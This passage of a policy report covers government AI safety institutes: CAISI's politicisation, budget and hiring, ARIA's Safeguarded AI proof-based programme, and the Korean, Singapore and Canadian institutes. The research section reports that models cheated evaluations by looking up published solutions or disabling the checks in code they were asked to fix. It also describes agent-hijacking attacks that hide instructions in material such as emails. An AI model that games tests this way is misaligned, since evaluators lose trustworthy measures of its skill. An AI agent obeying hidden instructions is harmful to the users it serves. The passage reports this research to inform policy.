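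Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had announced him in April as the next director without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

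### Closer to the White House

Trump started calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and the agencies adopted the term. On 30 September NIST updated its main AI page, which is now headed *Super intelligence*. By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

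On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The article does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The former officials may know this only second-hand, and informal reporting could mean anything from a weekly phone call to getting every finding approved in advance.

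Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that it has done so. But an informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one, because there is no published rule about who may see or change a draft. By contrast, when Sinclair Weeks tried to dismiss Allen Astin from the same agency in 1953, the public knew that Weeks had given the order and which test results he disliked.

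### What the center still publishes

CAISI still published some reports after the June order. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI 2026). Later that month it published a joint report with UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI 2026). Either the order never covered Chinese models or someone made an exception for them.

Those reports seem to have become narrower, too. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August that the center had reportedly stopped publishing those results. He also asked why officials had blocked its other reports and removed the page about the agreements. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped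 publishing its research altogether. Late that month the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still showed the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under news.

The center has published on Chinese models and not on American ones, probably because the government wants to advertise the weaknesses of Chinese products and keep the abilities of American ones to itself. The risk of helping attackers can't explain the difference, since anyone can download the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and CAISI's own report warns that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks. Publishing selectively makes sense as a policy on technology rivalry, but it would mean that officials outside the center choose what it publishes for reasons that have little to do with science.

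The objections came from both parties. Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross to let the center publish as much as possible, because published findings help later researchers.

### Research on how to measure

Besides testing particular models, the center does some research, mostly on how to test. In January 2025 it published work on agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The researchers tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, using simulated tasks that outsiders had designed. The strongest existing attack for these tasks succeeded 11 percent of the time. Skilled attackers, working with the British institute, wrote new attacks, the best of which succeeded 81 percent of the time.

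The model was identical in both cases, so the first figure reflected the attacks more than the model. When the researchers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. Anyone who reports that a model resists hijacking, whether this model or a later one, therefore has to state how hard the testers tried and how many attempts they made.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a later post on the center's research blog, describes models that pass a test without doing the task. Some looked up published solutions to hacking exercises, and others switched off the checks in a program they were supposed to repair. A tester who counts only completed tasks will credit such a model with skill it lacks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, and that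 a tester will miss the mistake unless they read every step.

CAISI also rates models on a common scale, much like chess ratings. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher will solve it about 76 percent of the time, and a model 400 points higher about 91 percent, or odds of 10 to 1. The scale allows comparisons over time as long as the tasks are similar. It works badly for a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology, because a single number cannot represent both abilities.

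By these methods, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. The newest American models were well ahead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading ones completed a full exploit, meaning they ran their own code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 completed none.

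All of this is the kind of research NIST exists to do, and some of it is fundamental because it applies to models nobody has built yet. It is more like calibrating the NBS-6 clock than cooling ions. The center can measure whether and how often a model cheats, but finding out why training made it cheat is a different project.

NIST's list of the center's duties does not mention that project. The duties cover standards, voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and the defence of American interests abroad, and the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and chemical weapons. The duty closest to alignment is searching foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. The methods would presumably work on American models too, so a determined researcher could do useful work under that heading.

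In March 2026, Edwards reports, the center partnered with the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. This smaller project might eventually help alignment researchers elsewhere. If outsiders could experiment on a company's model without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing their questions, two of the usual objections to white-box access would be much weaker.

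### Ten million dollars, one year at a time

Congress gave the center $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for about 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing.

Transformer puts the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their computer systems. The loan also explains why Transformer estimates the British institute's budget at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press estimates it at eight times. Agencies normally repay at least part of such loans from later budgets, and this one equals a full year of the center's ordinary funding.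 The loan may pay for computers, but it is not a sound basis for hiring a research team.

The administration has asked to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials. The slides do not explain the extra $1 million in the starting figure. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut them slightly further. NIST might then lose some of the measurement scientists who are the best reason for putting the center there.

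The yearly budget process is slow as well as uncertain.

1. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department more than a year before the money is due.
2. The department and the White House budget office adjust the request to fit the president's priorities, and the president sends it to Congress.
3. The House and the Senate write separate versions and have to agree on one.
4. The president signs the result, ideally before the fiscal year starts on 1 October.

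In June 2026 NIST was still waiting for Congress to settle 2027 while its officials prepared the request for 2028.

Congress often misses the October deadline. It then usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending, and agencies generally can't use this money to start something new. If Congress passes nothing, much of the government closes. In autumn 2025 it closed for 43 days, and NIST's 2026 budget did not become law until January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

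NIST can carry unspent research money into later years, so the center does not lose all of it when the fiscal year ends in September. Salaries are a harder problem, because a manager who hires six people for a five-year project is relying on at least four budgets that Congress has not written. The manager will sensibly choose a project that can show results after one year. Wineland's ion group also depended on yearly appropriations, but Congress was unlikely to stop funding the nation's time standard. CAISI has no such protection, and its purpose has changed with each administration.

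### Hiring under federal rules

NIST has more freedom over pay than most federal agencies. Since the late 1980s it has used a few broad pay bands instead of the General Schedule's 15 narrow grades. Managers can start strong recruits well up a band and base raises on performance instead of years served. But the bands have the same ceiling as the General Schedule, so the center can pay its best specialists about as much as the British institute does, and far less than Anthropic does.

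New permanent employees also serve a probationary period, normally a year and sometimes longer for research scientists, during which they can be dismissed quickly and have very limited rights of appeal. At an established laboratory, this affects only a few recent arrivals, but in early 2025 it affected almost the whole AI Safety Institute. Since April 2025, probationers have also lost their jobs unless their agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

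The faster hiring routes lead to temporary jobs. A term appointment usually lasts between one and four years. Agencies can also use special appointments to hire AI experts without the ordinary competition, and can borrow people from universities and some non-profits for two years, with an extension to four. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center should attract talented people for "tours of duty". This is a realistic way to staff an evaluation team, since one person can finish a dozen evaluations in two years. But like the British institute's fixed-term contracts, it is poorly suited to long projects.

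Paul Christiano is the best-known recruit. He was one of three people who proposed debate, and he led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The Commerce Department announced him as the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024 but didn't explain which hiring route it had used. A month earlier, the technology site VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because they thought the department's leaders had rushed the appointment and because they distrusted his links to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about extreme risks from AI.

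The quarrel shows how a political push can bring in a researcher whom normal hiring would have missed, with some loss of trust. Christiano stayed through the first renaming and the loss of three directors, and Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety in July 2026. So the center has kept at least one very good alignment theorist, though its official duties don't include an alignment programme for him to run.

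### Does it matter if the testing never stopped?

Two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that the center was carrying on with testing and research as before. Some evidence on the record supports them. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell quotes Anthropic's statement that the center's researchers had tested both the company's old and new safeguards that summer, and the Kimi K3 report came out after Fall had resigned.

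Testing is also the work most likely to survive a year of changing directors. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, so a team could start and finish an assessment between changes of director. A five-year study of how deception develops during training would have needed the support of Burns, Fall, Raman, and whoever comes next. There is no sign that the center started such a study, so it is unknown whether one would have survived.

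Some people who spoke to the Associated Press expected closer ties to the White House to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute's experience makes that plausible. But the administration had already asked for $28 million by June, months before the reported change, and Kratsios supported more resources in July, so the center could evidently win White House support without reporting to it. Trump has also called warnings about AI a hoax, so any extra money would more likely go to hacking and competition with China than to the control of systems more capable than people.

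### Bills to protect it or move it

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, as the bill's first co-sponsor. The bill would establish the center in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits that spending, and yearly appropriations would still determine how much the center receives.

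The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million and removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both amendments. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, had said that funding should perhaps be higher still (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*), but he did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer explains that a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

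The amendments that passed matter more for research. According to the House Science Committee, Foushee's amendment adds research on explainability and interpretability, and another requires the center to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Foushee's would give the center a legal basis for studying why models behave as they do, which its current list of duties does not provide.

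A statute would make the center harder to abolish and might reassure recruits, but it would do less to prevent events like those of 2026. The Bureau of Standards had a founding statute when Weeks tried to remove Astin, and none of the amendments the committee adopted gives the director a fixed term or the right to publish. A bill meant to protect research would need both, along with funding that lasts longer than a year.

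Others want to move the center. H.R. 9363 orders a study of taking it out of NIST, and Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, reports that lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as possible homes. Supporters of a move argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Energy would suit fundamental research best of the three, because its laboratories have large computers and contractors who can pay above the civil service ceiling. But the president would still have authority over the center after a move, and the reorganisation would take at least a year.

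The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would keep the center in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, and authorise $100 million. Cybersecurity Dive describes the center's main new job as certifying the independent auditors that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire. That work has deadlines and powerful clients, and would quickly take priority over research. But if private auditors did the routine testing, the center could instead be free to study questions that no company will pay an auditor to answer. The draft would need to reserve staff and money for that research.

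Neither proposal was close to becoming law after the November elections. H.R. 9363 has had no reported action since the committee vote in June, and it faces the same January deadline as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The larger draft had little chance in the old Congress because most Democrats rejected its limits on state AI laws.

The Democratic majorities that take over in January may be more generous. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million, and an industry coalition asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards within two days of the vote, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Obernolte's bill had no opponents in committee, so its supporters could reintroduce it quickly. They would have to reconcile it with Trahan's Frontier Act, which would create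 an under secretary for AI security who could protect the center or take over its work. Trump would still have to sign whatever they passed.

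## Public research bodies at a distance from ministers: ARIA and institutes in Korea, Singapore and Canada

The British and American institutes are part of government departments, so ministers and presidents can change their leaders or their work at short notice. A government can also pay for research through a body outside the civil service, as the United States does with its contractor-run laboratories. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science modelled on the American defence agency DARPA, has committed £59 million to mathematical methods for making AI safe. Korea and Singapore placed their AI safety institutes in existing research organisations. Canada kept its institute in a government department but pays for the research through two such organisations.

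### What ARIA's statute protects

Unlike the UK AI Security Institute, ARIA has its own statute. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (UK Parliament, 2022) makes ARIA a separate legal body and not a servant of the Crown, so its staff are not civil servants. ARIA may do research itself or pay others to do it, and it may favour projects with a high risk of failure. A minister can direct its work only on national security grounds. The minister appoints the chair, who appoints the executives, and the minister can veto the chair's choices only on the same grounds.

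A new government could undo all of this, though some parts would take more effort than others.

| Protection | What the law provides | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation before February 2032, and after that both Houses of Parliament must agree | Pass a new Act, at any time |
| Money | Ministers may make grants and attach conditions, but the Act sets no minimum | Pay less, or add conditions |
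| Leadership | The chair chooses the executives | Replace the chair, whom a minister may remove on any grounds the minister considers appropriate |
| Pay | ARIA sets its staff's pay with the minister's consent | Refuse consent |
| Procurement | ARIA is exempt from the main rules on public contracts | Amend the procurement law |
| Confidentiality | Freedom-of-information law does not cover ARIA | Add ARIA to the list of bodies it covers, which ministers can probably do by order |

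When Parliament replaced the old contract rules, it repealed the clause that exempted ARIA from them and put a new exemption in the Procurement Act 2023.

ARIA's most serious weakness is its lack of guaranteed money. A minister who wanted to be rid of it before 2032 could leave it in place with very little to spend. So far, governments have promised it substantial funding. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) record an initial commitment of £800 million. In 2025 a Labour government promised at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*. That is about £250 million a year for all of ARIA's subjects, nearly four times the AI Security Institute's budget.

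Ministers have also approved high pay at ARIA. Its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, received a package worth £455,000 in 2024–25, more than three times the highest salary in the AI Security Institute's adverts for technical staff. A chief executive's pay is a poor guide to what a scientist would get, but it shows that a British public body can pay well above civil service rates. ARIA could use this freedom to hire a permanent alignment team, but it currently hires programme directors for a few years each, who fund researchers in universities and companies.

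The exemption from freedom-of-information law saves ARIA's small staff some paperwork, but it also prevents the public from using that law to obtain ARIA's internal documents. Labour tried to remove the exemption in opposition but has kept it in government. The minister responsible for ARIA can still require information from it, the state's auditor examines its accounts, the parliamentary ombudsman can investigate it, and freedom-of-information law covers the department that funds it.

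### A model, a specification and a proof

ARIA's main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad. He wanted people to be able to use a powerful AI system without having to understand or trust it. The system would have to supply evidence that its work was safe, in a form a simple program could check.

The approach in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes the relevant part of the world mathematically, including whatever is uncertain about it. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier checks a certificate, which *Safeguarded AI* defines as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification.

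Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank.

1. The world model: the town draws between 4 and 6 cubic metres of water a minute, and the pump can add anything from 0 to 10.
2. The specification: the tank must never hold less than 20 cubic metres or more than 100.
3. The certificate: if the tank holds between 30 and 90 cubic metres now, it will still hold between 30 and 90 a minute from now.

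If the certificate is true for one minute, it is true for every later minute, so the verifier only has to check one.

The verifier also only has to check tank levels below 36 cubic metres and above 84. From 36, the worst the AI can do is switch the pump off while the town draws 6, which leaves 30. From 84, the worst is to pump 10 while the town draws 4, which leaves 90. Nothing the AI does between those levels can violate the certificate. When the tank holds 32, for example, the verifier must confirm that the AI always adds at least 4. The controller may be a neural network that nobody understands, because there are known methods for calculating limits on a small network's output over a narrow range of inputs.

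Real demand is less predictable, so a certificate usually gives a bound on the risk. Suppose the world model allows a one-in-a-billion chance each minute that the town draws some other amount, and the tank can leave its safe range only if that happens. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that the tank leaves its safe range in a year is at most about 1 in 1,900.

The proof covers only the model, so if the engineers left burst pipes out of the model, a burst pipe will empty the tank however good the certificate is. Nora Ammann, who took over the programme from Dalrymple, concedes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions.

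This limits what the method can do for alignment. Engineers can describe a water tank in a few lines, but nobody knows how to write honesty as a formula or model everyone a general-purpose assistant might talk to. Safeguarded AI does little to make a system itself trustworthy, and is better suited to using a system that might be misaligned for narrow tasks whose results people can check.

Even for narrow tasks, proofs have taken too much work. Ammann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. Checking a proof is mechanical and takes little effort, but finding one is hard, and she is betting that AI can take over that part. In 2026 a group using ordinary AI models translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original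 data. As far as Ammann's account shows, ARIA did not fund that work, but it is the kind of result she hopes to make routine.

The theoretical side of the programme is clearly mission-directed fundamental research. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, and expects them to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and certificates. The languages must handle computer code, physical motion, chance, and uncertainty that can't be given a probability. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann compares the most ambitious version with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most commercial databases. One project, led by Vanessa Kosoy, is on a mathematical theory of how learning systems can be safe, and is much closer to alignment than the rest.

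### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple's original plan had three parts. Theorists and programmers would build the tools, a non-profit would receive £18 million to develop specialised AI that could use them, and other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing a power grid. He hoped that good demonstrations would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its proofs.

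Nine teams received money for the third strand in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA never made the second strand's main award of £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably reject every application, because companies' models had improved so quickly that he expected them to learn the necessary skills without ARIA's help. When one colleague asked whether they could stop, Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive, in a single call.

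ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and then cancelled the second phase of the applications strand, which would have extended the work on physical systems. The strand's existing projects could run to their planned end. New applications would be in cybersecurity, because AI was making attacks easier and because software gives quicker feedback than a power grid. ARIA also said that events had disproved one of the programme's premises, that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

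Ammann wrote in her revised plan of May 2026 that she also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme has since awarded £22 million to eight projects that use AI to prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android phones. An open call offers other teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

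ARIA's reasons are sensible. Few public bodies would abandon an £18 million competition because its subject had become obsolete, and a ministry might well have awarded the money anyway. But moving so quickly made ARIA a less patient funder. It had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids that it then did not consider, and the teams working on physical systems lost their expected next phase. The new security teams work in eight-week sprints, each followed by an attack from independent testers.

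Ammann and Dalrymple chose to move to urgent work, without an order from any minister, because AI was advancing faster than they had planned for. Shielding researchers from politicians does not remove this pressure, which would also have affected a fundamental alignment programme at ARIA. Their whole programme is also due to end in December 2027, about three and a half years after it began.

Its results are modest so far. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects, published a paper in April 2026 on combining certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. Each part's certificate relies on assumptions about neighbouring parts, which the other certificates have to guarantee. The problem is important because nobody could verify a national grid in one piece. On the applied side, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug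 supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA has not yet announced a verified system in everyday use, and the security projects are too new to have produced one.

The programme does well on two conditions that the AI Security Institute has difficulty meeting. Its researchers need no privileged access, since they can use any model that is good at writing proofs, and the tools they build are open-source by default. But Ammann lists the reliability of future models among her open questions. She needs AI that remains reasonably steerable, which the programme is not designed to provide.

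### A chair with a second job

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, as its managing director of international affairs. He would deal with governments outside North America and intended to keep his post at ARIA. Clifford had written the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in her 4 September letter, which also raised the Hugging Face attack. She asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence and what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information leaking from ARIA, and whether any conflict would be too serious to resolve by having ARIA's chair step out of certain decisions.

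Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later. He wrote that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, notes that the facts fit both accounts. The dates favour the Guardian's account, since he had been content with both jobs throughout August and gave one up as soon as MPs objected.

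The science minister, Chris McDonald, told the committee on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed the conflict under the general code for members of public boards (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. The department's most senior official approved this.

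McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November, on stricter terms, while the department began looking for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider strengthening the procedures. He did not answer Onwurah's hardest question, which was what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage, and his letter summarised the assessment but did not include it. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that she had already said that "questions remain".

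There is no public evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic. ARIA's programme directors choose the projects, so a chair would have found it hard to steer a particular grant. He could have had more influence through the executives he appointed and ARIA's general direction, which are also the hardest things to cover with a recusal rule. Almost any decision about AI could help or harm a company of Anthropic's size. Dalrymple, for instance, hoped that AI companies would use his programme's tools to train their next models. A chair who recused himself from every such subject could have taken little part in much of ARIA's work.

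The dispute shows that independence from ministers does not bring independence from companies, and can even leave fewer people watching for conflicts of interest. The 2022 Act lets ministers make regulations about such conflicts at ARIA, but it does not bar a chair from working for a company in a field ARIA funds. Officials reviewed this arrangement for a month and approved it. Criticism from MPs and journalists ended it within days, but they could criticise it only because the appointment was public. A less visible conflict, such as a board member's shares or a programme director's next job, would be harder to discover in a body exempt from freedom-of-information law.

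Amin and Wichers had earlier reported, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, that ARIA made awards to American technology companies and venture capital projects, some of which had set up British subsidiaries only days or weeks beforehand. One award, of nearly £9 million, went to an AI hardware company backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. ARIA answered that more than 80 percent of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that its contracts with foreign organisations bring the benefits back to the country. That is a fair defence of hiring foreign expertise, but it does not address whether a body that might one day publish unwelcome findings about AI companies should have so many financial ties to the industry.

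A public alignment laboratory could copy ARIA's statute and easily close these gaps. The law creating it could bar the chair and senior staff from working for AI developers during their terms and for about a year afterwards, and require the laboratory to publish their financial interests. Some good candidates would turn down the job under these rules, because nearly everyone with the right experience has worked for a developer or might want to.

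### Korea, Singapore and Canada

The governments of Korea, Singapore and Canada used existing research bodies, so they did not have to write a statute to create a new organisation. An established body already has a payroll, a legal identity and colleagues in neighbouring fields, and its staff's jobs do not depend on one small institute surviving.

Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory that helped develop the country's digital mobile telephone network in the 1990s. The researchers work for ETRI and are not civil servants. The government planned a staff of about 30, which would cost about £4.5 million a year at £150,000 a head, the British figure used earlier for grants, and probably less at Korean salaries. Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute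 a legal basis.

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024. The university employs the researchers, so they can publish and supervise students like other academics. The S$50 million that the government announced for the centre in 2022 also has to cover its older work on subjects such as privacy.

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about £5 million a year, and divided the research between two organisations. CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects proposed by scientists who remain employees of their universities. The National Research Council, a federal agency whose scientists are public employees, works on the government's priorities. A minister with an urgent question can therefore go to the National Research Council without taking anyone off a CIFAR project. Irving's time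 at the British institute shows why it needs a similar division, which it currently lacks.

All three institutes took part in a joint study in 2025. Singapore's institute led a group of governments in testing two open-weight models in ten languages, including Korean, French, Malay and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The testers also used another AI model to grade the answers, but found it unreliable enough that people still had to check its judgements. Small countries have good reason to want this knowledge, because American companies test mostly in English.

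The project was an evaluation, though, and did not explain why a safeguard that works in English fails in another language. None of the three institutes is large enough to run a major alignment programme while meeting its government's requests for tests. ARIA and CIFAR have both put money into the UK institute's Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. For a small institute, joining such a fund may be a better way to support fundamental research than hiring two or three theorists.
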